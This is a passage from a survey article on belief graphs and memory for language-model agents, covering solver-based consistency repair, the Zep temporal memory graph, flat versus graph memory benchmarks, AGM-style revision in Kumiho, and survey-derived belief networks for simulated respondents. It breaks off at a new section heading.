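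Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of the questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 percent, the solver had failed to correct a false belief, usually because the model was too confident in it or there was too little evidence against it. In about another 30 percent, an important rule was missing. For example, the system concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because the graph did not include the fact that people have two.

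A solver can use only the beliefs in the graph, and it will reject a true belief if enough false ones contradict it. This problem isn't specific to how REFLEX assigns penalties. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes a method that makes a contradictory set of claims consistent by deleting as few as possible. Suppose one true claim contradicts two false claims that are compatible with each other. The method would delete the true claim and keep the false ones, because that takes one deletion instead of two.

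*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) leaves the choice to the model instead of the solver. The solver finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints and passes it back to the model, which compares it with the original text and corrects its translation. This is better if the contradiction came from a misreading. It can't help if the text itself is wrong, or if the model's mistakes don't produce a contradiction.

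Inconsistency on its own may also become less of a problem as models improve. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, found that larger models more often pass checks that their beliefs are consistent. It scores honesty separately from accuracy, because a model can honestly report a false belief.

An agent that represents a particular person has to keep that person's contradictions and mistakes. The resident might well think that nobody can check who watches the footage, agree that cameras without that check threaten privacy, and still not feel that these cameras threaten theirs. A solver that resolves the contradiction gives the agent a view that the resident never expressed.

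### What an outside layer adds to a reasoning model

Current reasoning models pick out premises and draw intermediate conclusions in their own output, which is much of what Selection-Inference made a weaker model do. Results on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, show that a scaffold's advantage can disappear quickly. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 28.2 percent of the puzzles alone and 71.7 percent when it translated them into constraints for a solver. In tests for *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, three newer models solved between 98.5 and 100 percent of a sample from ZebraLogic without a solver.

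The advantage returns on larger problems. On the hard part of *HyperLogic*, which has too many possibilities to work through in text, none of seven models got more than 16 percent right by answering directly. Their scores rose by 17 to 40 points when they could write and run code, including calls to a solver, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 55.7 percent. Adding a ready-made library for setting up logic problems helped five models and made two worse. Here the model decides when to use a solver, whereas REFLEX puts every answer through one. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) similarly finds that larger models have less trouble combining steps but still have severe trouble searching many combinations.

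A solver needs a correct translation of the problem, which *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) identifies as the bottleneck in many such systems. On an EntailmentBank task, GPT-4o's score fell from 81.8 to 27.4 percent when He and Wang had it translate the problems into Prolog, a logic programming language. The questions rely on rules that are implicit in the meaning of ordinary words, and the translations left them out. Some of the drop may instead come from the lack of a sample translation to imitate, since GPT-4o also did poorly in Prolog on ZebraLogic without one. REFLEX avoids most of this problem by leaving its statements in English. The model judges whether one sentence supports another, and the solver handles only labels and numerical penalties.

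The choice of formal language also matters. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model did better on large logic-grid puzzles when it wrote constraints for an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of conditions can all hold. But on BoardgameQA, where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, it scored 60.1 percent with the SMT solver and 82.1 percent with answer set programming, which allows rules with exceptions. Everyday opinions have many exceptions, so the BoardgameQA result is probably more relevant to belief graphs.

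*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) combines the two approaches in a way that tolerates some bad translations. A model writes a proof, listing the premises behind each step, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. A theorem prover checks each step separately and discards any it can't prove. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover uses the original premises and the remaining steps to try to prove the statement or its negation.

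The tests covered five current models, most of them small, cheap versions. The method averaged 78.8 percent on ProverQA, a set of problems with six to nine steps, compared with 65.0 percent for chain of thought. On FOLIO, where people wrote the problems, it averaged 88.4 percent, compared with 80.9. Across all the tests, the prover changed 326 answers for the better and 19 for the worse. On two easier sets, translating the whole problem at once worked just as well. The method never overrules a confident "true" or "false", so it mainly corrects answers that are too cautious. The FOLIO gain is less certain, because *HyperLogic* cites an audit that found mistakes in 42.5 percent of that benchmark's formal translations. Correcting the answer key moved scores by 11 to 23 points, more than the method's 7.5-point gain.

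The case for using an outside layer to handle probabilities has also narrowed. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), which develops the idea of programs that mix English and code, argues that reasoning models have so far been trained to solve problems rather than to do probabilistic inference. It leaves open whether future models might learn probabilistic inference anyway.

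In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments and gave them all the relevant probabilities. Models updated their estimates badly with reasoning switched off, but with it on they came very close to the exact answer on the simpler version of the test. On a harder version that requires simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its estimates were nearly right. Filbry and colleagues conclude that scaffolds which fix most of the probability model in advance may no longer be necessary.

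They did find that better reasoning doesn't keep a model's probabilities consistent across separate chats. They collected models' probabilities for related future events and looked for sets that break the basic rules of probability, such as 0.6 and 0.5 for two outcomes that can't both happen. When each question went to a separate chat, more than half of the sets broke a rule in almost every comparison. When all the questions were in one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. Because nothing carried the numbers from one chat to the next, Filbry and colleagues recommend that an agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs between conversations, while the model does the updating itself. People could also inspect this record.

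## Knowledge graphs that change over time: Zep and the tests of graph memory

A record that lasts from one conversation to the next must be updated when facts stop being true. Reasoning on Graphs can't do this because it only reads its graph. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe a memory service that builds a knowledge graph from a conversation as it happens and dates the facts. They all work for the company that sells the service. The company's current documentation, *Context Graph overview*, describes much the same design for both business knowledge and agent memory. MiroFish, a simulation system covered in a later section, also uses Zep.

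### From a message to a dated fact

Suppose a user called Nadia tells an assistant on 10 January: "I live in Leeds, round the corner from my sister." Zep handles the message in five steps:

1. It stores the message unchanged, with the time Nadia sent it. Anything Zep later derives from the message keeps a link back to it.
2. A language model reads the message, along with the four before it, and lists the entities: Nadia, Leeds and the sister.
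3. Zep searches the graph for entities with similar names or descriptions, and the model decides whether any of them is the same thing. This stops "Leeds" and "Leeds, West Yorkshire" from becoming two nodes.
4. The model writes facts as edges between pairs of entities, such as (Nadia, lives in, Leeds), and checks whether the graph already has them.
5. The model dates each fact. For a statement in the present tense it uses the date of the message, so the graph has Nadia living in Leeds from 10 January, even if she has been there for years.

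On 20 March Nadia writes: "I moved to Bristol two weeks ago." Counting back gives 6 March. The model compares the new fact with related facts in the graph and notices that it contradicts the one about Leeds. Zep then ends the Leeds fact on the date the Bristol fact begins, without deleting it:

| Fact | True from | True until | Entered in graph | Retired from graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia lives in Leeds | 10 January | 6 March | 10 January | 20 March |
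| Nadia lives in Bristol | 6 March | – | 20 March | – |

The "true" columns describe Nadia's life, and the other two describe what the graph contained. These can differ, as on 10 March, when Nadia lived in Bristol but the graph still listed her in Leeds. If the assistant booked a dentist in Leeds that day, someone checking the record can see that the graph didn't yet include the move, so the assistant hadn't ignored it.

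When facts conflict, Zep always prioritizes the newer one. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, warn against a single newest-wins rule, because conflicts have different causes. The world may have changed, as when Nadia moves; the user may be correcting a mistake; or both statements may hold in different settings, such as a preference for coffee at work and tea at home. Zep's rule suits the move. But if Nadia writes on 25 March, "I live in Bath, not Bristol," to correct a mistake, the graph would wrongly show her living in Bristol from 6 to 25 March.

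The fact that Nadia lives round the corner from her sister is harder to update. It is no longer true, but the message about Bristol doesn't mention her sister. Zep will mark the fact as ended only if the model happens to compare it with the new one and recognizes the connection.

### Finding the fact again

Zep combines three searches. One matches words, one compares meanings as vectors, and one starts from particular nodes and collects everything within a set number of edges. The third can find relevant facts that the other two might miss. If Nadia asks for a good dentist, her question shares no words with "Nadia lives in Bristol" and isn't especially close to it in meaning. But the third search can start from recent messages, and Nadia is always linked to the messages she sends, so her home city is only a couple of edges away.

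Zep then ranks the results. It can favour facts that come up often in the conversation or lie close to a chosen entity, or it can use a slower model to score each result against the question. The top-ranked facts go into the prompt with their date ranges. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time during retrieval. Zep can therefore return the Leeds fact alongside the Bristol one, and the answering model has to read the dates correctly.

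Zep also groups closely connected entities into communities and writes a summary of each. This idea comes from GraphRAG, which *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. Ordinary retrieval does badly on these questions because no single passage contains the answer. As *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the method, a model extracts entities and relationships from the documents, an algorithm divides the resulting graph into communities, and the model summarizes them from the bottom up. To answer a question, the model judges which summaries are helpful and combines them. *From Local to Global* reports more comprehensive and varied answers than ordinary retrieval gives. The top-level summaries were also competitive with a method that summarizes the source text without a graph, while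 using a fraction of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GraphRAG suits a collection that doesn't change, whereas Zep uses a different grouping algorithm so that a new entity can join the community that most of its neighbours belong to. These communities gradually diverge from what a full recalculation would give, so Zep still has to recalculate them from time to time.

### What the vendor measured

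Rasmussen and colleagues first tested Zep on Deep Memory Retrieval, a set of 500 short conversations with one question each. Zep scored 94.8 percent with GPT-4 Turbo, and pasting the whole conversation into the prompt scored 94.4 percent. They put little weight on this result because each conversation has only 60 messages, which fit easily into a prompt.

LongMemEval is harder. In the version used to test Zep, chat histories average 115,000 tokens, and the questions fall into six types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o.

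| What the question needs | Whole history in prompt | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| A user's preference | 20.0 | 56.7 |
| Times and dates | 45.1 | 62.4 |
| Several sessions together | 44.3 | 57.9 |
| A detail the user mentioned | 81.4 | 92.9 |
| A fact that has changed | 78.2 | 83.3 |
| A detail the assistant mentioned | 94.6 | 80.4 |
| All questions | 60.2 | 71.2 |

The overall gain is 11 points, which the paper reports as an 18.5 percent improvement. Zep also cut the average prompt to 1,600 tokens and the response time from 28.9 seconds to 2.58. The timings exclude the work of building the graph, which takes several model calls per message.

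The gain on changed facts is surprisingly small, since Zep's dates are meant to track such changes. The weaker GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower on these questions with Zep than with the full history, 74.4 percent against 76.9. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble interpreting Zep's dates.

The bigger problem is that the test compares Zep only with giving the model the full history. The researchers also tried to run MemGPT, an earlier memory system, but couldn't get it to answer the questions. A plain search over the same messages would also have produced a short prompt, so the test can't separate the benefit of the graph from the benefit of a shorter prompt.

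### The same models with and without a graph

In an early comparison, *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested text chunks, triples, single facts and summaries, and found that different forms suited different tasks. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) went further in *Does Memory Need Graphs?* by changing the parts of a memory system one at a time. They built their own graph and non-graph memories, using the same models for both.

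Their flat memory stores an entry for each chat session, with a summary, a list of facts and some keywords. Their graph stores entities with short descriptions, joined by relations. As evidence, each memory returns either the five original sessions that its best entries point to or only its 20 best entries. In the results below, GPT-4o-mini built the memories and GPT-4o answered.

| LongMemEval version | Evidence returned | Flat (%) | Graph (%) |
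|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter histories | original sessions | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Shorter histories | entries only | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Longer histories | original sessions | 63.8 | 75.4 |
| Longer histories | entries only | 62.0 | 59.2 |

So the graph was better at locating the right conversation but worse as a substitute for it. In one failure, the graph returned "triple the price" and "flea market find" as separate entities, and the model couldn't connect them to the painting in the question. However, the entries-only comparison somewhat disadvantages the graph, because 20 flat entries, each covering a whole session, contain far more information than 20 entity descriptions.

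The 13-point lead on shorter histories is also hard to explain by better retrieval alone. The share of relevant sessions among the top five rose only from 92.8 to 96.9 percent. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B did both jobs, a similar improvement in retrieval raised accuracy by less than one point. On the longer histories the two gains were closer, with retrieval improving by about 10 points and accuracy by about 12.

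The kind of graph matters a lot. Linking similar entries to each other made retrieval worse than with the flat memory. A standard graph of names and triples did about as well as the flat memory on shorter histories and worse on longer ones. Only the version with written descriptions of each entity beat the flat memory on both. Following edges from the first matches to their neighbours made almost no difference when the results were ranked well, and made retrieval worse when they were ranked badly. The configuration in the table doesn't follow edges when it searches. Its advantage seems to come from organizing memories by entity, with a paragraph about each, which is rather different from the usual argument for graphs.

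| | Flat | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build, 19,200 sessions | 156 minutes | 1,181 minutes |
| Time to build, 51,600 sessions | 452 minutes | 1,781 minutes |
| Search time per question, shorter histories | 45 ms | 44 ms |
| Search time per question, longer histories | 240 ms | 574 ms |
| Stored tokens, shorter histories | 5.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Stored tokens, longer histories | 14.0 million | 27.6 million |

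Building the graph took four to eight times as long. Hu and colleagues consider this manageable because an agent can do it after a session ends, when nobody is waiting. The graph's best results also require the answering model to read five full sessions. At the average session length, that is roughly 10,000 tokens per question, about six times what Zep used.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that their graph, like Zep's, did badly on questions about what the assistant had said. Theirs did badly because they had built it from the user's messages only, to save effort.

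### How often the updates happen

HaluMem, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, directly tests how well memory systems update stored information. Its conversations contain many changes to earlier information, and it measures how many of them reach the memory. Hu and colleagues reprint the original results for five commercial or open-source systems. Zep scored highest, but it made only 47.3 percent of the updates correctly and missed nearly all the rest. On longer conversations, its score fell to 37.4 percent. Mem0, a popular memory system, made 25.5 percent of the updates correctly on the shorter set, and its graph version made 24.5 percent.

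Zep's lead made little difference to the answers, with Zep getting 55.5 percent of the questions right and Mem0 53.0 percent. In Hu and colleagues' own tests on HaluMem, their graph reached 63.2 percent with the GPT models. A flat memory that kept every summary, fact and keyword as a separate entry, and never updated any of them, reached 66.4 percent. If the old and new facts both reach the prompt, a capable model can often work out which is current.

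### When plain files did better

Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* that the usual benchmarks don't really require structured memory, because a simple search can find most of the answers. Their benchmark, StructMemEval, uses problems that people would solve by keeping organized notes. The agent has to trace relationships through a family or company, keep track of a user who moves around, settle shared expenses, or compare a user's tastes across many reviews.

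The main test compares four systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 51 long scenarios. Plain retrieval returns the ten messages closest to the question. Mem0 extracts short memories and has a model add, update or delete them. Its graph version, Mem0-G, extracts triples. Much like Zep, it marks outdated triples as invalid instead of deleting them (*GASim*, 2026). Mem-agent lets the model write and edit text files.

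| Memory | Moves and other changes (%) | Family and company trees (%) | Shared expenses (%) | Tastes (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Mem0-G | 0 | 72 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Text files | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 | 59 |

The graph didn't help even with family trees, which are already graphs. On problems about change, the version with a graph solved none of them. Shutova and colleagues ask readers not to rank the systems from these scores, since they used the default settings and each category has only 10 to 15 scenarios. They didn't test Zep, and they don't report the tokens or time that each system used, so text files may have done better while using more of both.

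Plain retrieval works as long as everything relevant fits into the search results, so it did better on short problems. With ten shared expenses to settle, Gemini 3 Pro got every answer right using retrieval and 73 percent right using text files. With fifty, it got none right using retrieval and 20 percent right using text files.

One of the failures closely resembles the problem of Nadia's sister. A user living in Bali has neighbours called Franz and Elif, and another called Marie in Montreal. The agent gave each of them a file labelled "neighbour". When the user moved to Montreal, the agent updated the user's file but not the neighbours' files, so it counted all three as current neighbours. When the researchers gave the agent a hint about how to organize its notes, it listed neighbours under each city in the user's file and needed to change only one line to record the move.

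Such hints generally mattered more than the choice of memory system. In earlier runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they raised accuracy on problems about change from 64 to 79 percent for text files and from 62 to 81 percent for Mem0. For family trees, the hint tells the agent to give each person a file and link it to their relatives' files in both directions, which creates a graph in plain text. So the results are evidence against particular graph software more than against structure itself. Newer models didn't reliably organize their notes better without being told to. With the text files, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 27 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 35, though each had only one run.

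Even a correct record may not affect what the agent does. When a user who lived in Lisbon asked how to spend Saturday, one GPT-5.5 model recommended cafés and bookshops in Seattle. Shutova and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on its general knowledge over its memory of the user. *Operative Contexts* likewise distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour, and argues that tests of recall do not detect the difference.

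### Formal rules for revising a graph

Zep uses a language model to decide which facts conflict, and offers no guarantee about the result. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, tries to provide one for Kumiho, another commercial memory graph. (This is not the Park who built Smallville.) Kumiho stores each memory as a series of versions that nobody can edit. To revise "home city", the agent adds a new version containing Bristol, links it to the Leeds version it replaces, and moves the "current" label to the new one. Ordinary searches then skip the old version, but a person can still look it up.

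Park checks this procedure against AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who in 1985 proposed a set of conditions, or postulates, for rational changes of belief. The common idea, as *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* summarizes it, is to change as little as possible. Park claims that Kumiho satisfies these:

- **Success:** after a revision, the new statement is among the current beliefs.
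- **Inclusion:** the revision adds nothing else.
- **Vacuity:** if the new statement is compatible with the current beliefs, all of them stay.
- **Consistency:** if the new statement doesn't contradict itself, the resulting beliefs don't contradict each other.
- **Extensionality:** logically equivalent statements produce the same result.
- **Relevance and Core-Retainment:** when the system gives up a belief, it drops only statements that helped to support it.

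Park rejects another AGM postulate, Recovery, which requires that giving up a belief and then accepting it again restores everything lost when it was given up. Kumiho keeps the old versions, but someone has to restore them deliberately. It remains open whether Kumiho satisfies two more postulates, which concern revising by several statements at once.

If the claims hold, a revision always takes effect and never wipes out unrelated memories. This guarantee applies only after the agent has turned a sentence into a title, a summary and other fields. Park states that the proofs don't cover that step, and that the agent may store two sentences with the same meaning in different ways.

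Consistency also doesn't rule out conflicting facts. The proofs treat every triple as logically independent of every other, so "home city: Leeds" and "home city: Bristol" don't contradict each other. Kumiho drops Leeds only because the agent files Bristol under the same title. If the agent instead creates a new memory called "recent move", both cities stay current and the beliefs still count as consistent.

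This also seems to violate Vacuity. If the two cities are compatible, Vacuity requires Kumiho to keep both, but an ordinary revision drops Leeds. A rule that people have only one home city would fix that, but the triples would then no longer be independent, and Park's proof of Consistency for single facts assumes that they are.

Kumiho passes all 49 of Park's automated tests of the postulates, which shows that the software follows its specification in those cases. It also scores 93.3 percent on LoCoMo-Plus, a test of whether an agent remembers earlier constraints when a later request is worded very differently. The benchmark's developers got results in the mid-80s when they repeated the test. Park attributes the high score mainly to better indexing and ranking, so the score isn't much evidence that the postulates are useful.

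A more practical feature lets the agent record that one memory depends on another. If it had linked "lives near her sister" to "lives in Leeds", Kumiho could follow the link after the move and flag the first memory for review. The agent has to identify the dependency and record it beforehand.

### Updating a record and changing one's mind

Nadia knows where she lives, so when she reports a move the agent should believe her. Opinions don't usually change just because someone says otherwise. Suppose a neighbour tells the resident from the street-camera interview that the cameras are no threat to privacy. If the resident revises by that statement, Success requires accepting it, so an agent that revised its opinions this way would agree with whoever had spoken last. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) states the underlying assumption that the new information is correct beyond doubt and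 only the older beliefs may be wrong. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) includes this deference to new information among the main criticisms of the theory. Another is that the original postulates don't constrain how a series of revisions should depend on what came before.

A careful designer could instead store "the neighbour thinks the cameras are no threat". That record would be accurate, but it would leave the resident's own view unchanged. A real resident might shift slightly, from 0.53 opposed to 0.50, or become more opposed out of dislike for the neighbour.

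Zep could record that the resident opposed the cameras until June and supported them afterwards, and link to the message that revealed the change. But Zep and Kumiho both record a new opinion only after someone reports it. To predict the change from the neighbour's remark, a program would need the strength of the resident's opinion and the reasons for it, which a plain triple leaves out, and some measure of how much the resident trusts the neighbour.

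## Belief networks estimated from surveys

People rarely state every opinion that an agent playing them would need. One way to fill the gaps is to use what people with similar views tend to think. A survey belief network maps which opinions go together in a population, based on survey answers. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) used one to set up role-playing agents. Its first draft dates from June 2024, so social simulation had at least one example of structured beliefs before Li and colleagues published their complaint in 2025.

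### From 64 statements to nine factors

The data come from a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 64 statements on subjects such as health, religion, politics and the supernatural. The scale ran from −3 ("certainly false") to +3 ("certainly true") and had no zero, so respondents could not give a neutral answer.

Factor analysis turns these ratings into a network. It starts with the correlation between every pair of statements, 2,016 in all, and looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would account for those correlations. Each statement has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely people's answers follow that factor. If the factors are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between statements a and b is roughly

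r_ab ≈ Σ_k λ_ak × λ_bk

where λ_ak is the loading of statement a on factor k. For example, two statements with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and zero on the rest, should have a correlation of about 0.56.

The first draft used 18 statements from two factors, one about ghosts and the supernatural and the other about partisan politics. The final version uses all 64 statements and nine factors, which together account for 72 percent of the variance in the correlations. Each statement belongs to the factor on which it has the highest loading, and statements connect to each other only through a shared factor.

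The researchers name the factors after seeing which statements they contain, and the names don't always fit. The "psychics" factor covers mind reading and telekinesis, but also whether astronauts landed on the moon and whether lightning can strike the same place twice. The answers varied together in this sample, but a person's view about lightning presumably doesn't cause them to doubt the moon landing.

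### One opinion in the prompt

Chuang and colleagues built an agent for each respondent. The prompt gives the person's age, gender, education, race, income, home town, state and political leaning. It also includes one of the person's real opinions, the seed, which is their answer to the statement with the highest loading on a factor. For the partisan factor, the statement is that states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths. The model then rates other statements in character, and the program compares its ratings with the real person's.

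The error for person i and agent i′ is the average gap between their ratings over the set X of test statements:

MAE = (1/|X|) × Σ_x |o_{i,x} − o_{i′,x}|

Here o_{i,x} is the person's rating of statement x, and o_{i′,x} is the agent's. If the person chose +1 and the agent chose +3, the error on that statement is 2. These are the average errors for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo):

| Information in the prompt | Average error |
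|---|---|
| None | 1.68 |
| Demographics | 1.70 |
| Demographics and an opinion from an unrelated factor | 1.67 |
| An opinion from the same factor | 1.48 |
| Demographics and an opinion from the same factor | 1.34 |
| The same, plus the person's actual answer | 0.42 |

Demographics alone didn't help, and neither did adding an unrelated opinion. A related opinion did help, especially when combined with demographics. It isn't clear why demographics should help only alongside a related opinion, and the effect may be partly noise. Adding demographics lowered the error by 0.14 here, but by only 0.05 or 0.06 when the researchers changed how randomly the model picks its words.

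The last row shows how loosely a prompt constrains a model. Even when the prompt contained the answer, ChatGPT was off by 0.42 on average. In the first draft's tests, its answers about the death penalty had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the opinions stated in the prompt.

Newer models haven't made demographics much more useful. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that personas with several demographic attributes brought no clear overall improvement and often made results worse. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the best model and the table both scored 58.9 percent. On values across 63 countries, the best model scored 27.7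 percent and the table 38.8 percent. The models' answers also depended too much on identity. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

### Ghosts and politics

In the first draft, which reports the two factors separately, adding the seed opinion cut ChatGPT's error from 2.54 to 1.29 on ghost topics but only from 1.32 to 1.25 on partisan topics. The demographics already include political leaning, so an opinion on gun control probably added little.

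Average error can also fall without the agent getting better at telling people apart. When given only demographics, the small model Mistral-7B gave every respondent the same answer on each ghost topic, yet its error was 1.82, compared with 2.54 for ChatGPT. Chuang and colleagues therefore also report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when the agents' answers fall in the same order as the people's and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On the ghost topics, the seed raised ChatGPT's tau from about zero to between 0.19 and 0.53, so the agents started to differ from one another in the way the people did.

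The researchers also checked whether the model was just repeating the word "true" or "false" from the seed. They added a reversed version of the seed statement with the opposite label, so that copying a label wouldn't help. They conclude that the alignment survives, which holds for most ghost topics, but on politics it largely disappears. For the statement that the climate is warming, ChatGPT's tau fell from 0.27 to 0.03 and Mistral's from 0.38 to 0.14, leaving both models below what they achieved from demographics alone.

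### What the network does

The network serves only to choose the seed opinion. The model never receives the factors or the loadings, so it must infer from its training what someone with that opinion probably thinks about everything else.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) surveyed 376 Americans on a different set of 64 statements, then gave GPT-4o one answer at a time and had it predict another. The correlations in its predictions tracked the human ones well (r = 0.77) but were too strong. Human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. This is partly because GPT-4o made a single best guess for each possible answer, which removes most of the scatter found among real people.

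*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) supports the same conclusion with newer models and a larger sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered as 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models' answers varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real respondents' answers.

It is unclear how much the factor analysis itself contributed. One can guess without a survey that someone who thinks people can talk to the dead also believes in ghosts, and Chuang and colleagues had no condition that chose the seed by similarity of wording. In Ma and Powell's test of this approach, GPT-4o predicted 43.5 percent of answers correctly from the three most similar statements, and 40.4 percent from three dissimilar statements that had the strongest correlations with the target in the survey. For 24 of the 64 targets, however, the dissimilar statements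 carried more information, and GPT-4o did slightly better with them (42.0 percent against 41.2). A survey network is probably most useful for connections like these, which the wording doesn't reveal.

The network is static and computes nothing while the agent runs, so if someone persuades the agent to change its mind about gun laws, no program works out how its other opinions should change. Chuang and colleagues cite research in which belief networks predicted how a change in one attitude spread to related ones, but their own experiment includes no changes of opinion.

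A belief network estimated from surveys describes a population rather than one person's reasons. Suppose a survey showed that people who oppose street cameras usually distrust the police. That would help an agent guess what a resident who opposes the cameras thinks of the police, but it wouldn't reveal that the resident is bothered by the lack of a public log. A graph drawn from an interview with that resident is meant to capture this kind of reason.

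Opinions are also more closely connected in some people than in others. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that ideology mainly organizes the beliefs of the politically engaged. A network with one set of loadings for the whole population can't represent this difference between people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses Converse's argument to explain why simulated publics are too consistent.

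### Predicting answers without an agent

If the useful information lies in which answers go together, a program might be able to use it without role-play. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2026) tested this with a system called GEMS. Its graph has a node for each person, each demographic subgroup and each possible answer to each question. Edges connect people to their subgroups and to the answers they chose. GEMS predicts a response by estimating which missing edge is most likely to exist, a task called link prediction.

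A graph neural network learns a vector for every node by repeatedly combining information from the node's neighbours. All the people start out identical, so GEMS can tell them apart only by their edges. The probability that person u chooses answer c to question q is

p(c | u, q) = exp(z_u · z_c / τ) / Σ_c′ exp(z_u · z_c′ / τ)

where z_u and z_c are the vectors for the person and the answer, the sum covers all the options for that question, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top option. During training, the program hides some of the known answers and adjusts the vectors to predict them.

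Suh and colleagues tested three tasks:

- **Missing answers:** GEMS sees 40 percent of a person's answers and predicts the rest.
- **New people:** it sees only the person's background information, usually demographics.
- **New questions:** it knows the people, but nobody's answers to the question. Here it needs a language model to turn the text of each option into numbers, which a simple formula converts into a GEMS vector.

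The data came from OpinionQA (American opinion polls), Twin-2K (a survey of personality, economic preferences and reasoning) and a test of grammar and logic. On the test, the aim was to predict the option each person picked, whether or not it was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first for GEMS and then for the best language model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the same data.

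| Task | OpinionQA | Twin-2K | Grammar and logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 57.0 / 56.8 | 66.6 / 66.4 | 57.9 / 57.2 |
| New people | 50.7 / 50.5 | 62.5 / 61.9 | 57.1 / 56.7 |
| New questions | 50.1 / 51.8 | 60.4 / 60.8 | 52.5 / 54.1 |

GEMS is slightly ahead on the first two tasks and slightly behind on new questions, though by less than the variation between runs. On OpinionQA it has about 420,000 parameters, while the language models have 6.6 to 8.2 billion. It trained in less than an hour of GPU time, with roughly a hundredth of the compute fine-tuning used.

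Larger models without fine-tuning did worse. The best of them at predicting missing answers in OpinionQA was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 52.8 percent when it received eight of the person's earlier answers and reasoned in steps. With demographics alone, it scored 46.1 percent. XGBoost, a standard method using decision trees, scored 50.2 percent with the same information.

The comparison slightly favors GEMS. The fine-tuned models were given at most eight earlier answers in each prompt, while GEMS could use about 60 per person in Twin-2K. Increasing the number of answers from three to eight raised the best language model's Twin-2K score by about 2.5 points, so a longer prompt might well have put it ahead of GEMS.

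These results do support the idea behind Chuang and colleagues' seeds. On OpinionQA, both GEMS and the fine-tuned models scored about six points higher with some of a person's other answers than with only demographics.

### What the language model adds

Agents seem unnecessary for filling in missing answers when many people have already answered the same questions. GEMS supports this, as does a study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas*. In that study, a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how answers vary together, matched the best language-model respondents.

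Because GEMS matches the language models on missing answers and new people without reading the questions, survey accuracy is also weaker evidence that an agent reasons like the person it plays. On missing answers in OpinionQA, GEMS and the best language model were both right 53.4 percent of the time and both wrong 39.6 percent, so they had probably learned much the same patterns. On new questions, exactly one of them was right about 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent on missing answers, so reading the text seems to contribute something different there.

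GEMS works only with closed questions, where the possible answers are listed in advance. It can't explain an opinion, write a post or respond to a neighbour's argument. Suh and colleagues tested it only on Americans, and they warn against treating its vectors as causal explanations. A simulated public needs agents that can talk, but a good score on a questionnaire doesn't show that their conversations or changes of mind are realistic.

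Neither GEMS nor the best language model comes close to the limit of how well a person's answers can be predicted. When Twin-2K participants answered the same questions again later, they gave the same answer 81.7 percent of the time, about 15 points higher than either method's accuracy. Some of that gap may come from reasons and experiences that the survey didn't cover.

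## Causal belief graphs from interviews: GenMinds and HugAgent

A researcher can learn one resident's reasons by interviewing them and turning the answers into a graph. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, a position paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They propose a method called GenMinds but don't test it. Much of the same team also interviewed people about street cameras, housing and healthcare, and used the results to build HugAgent, a test of whether a model can predict what a particular person thinks.

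### Plausible talk and missing beliefs

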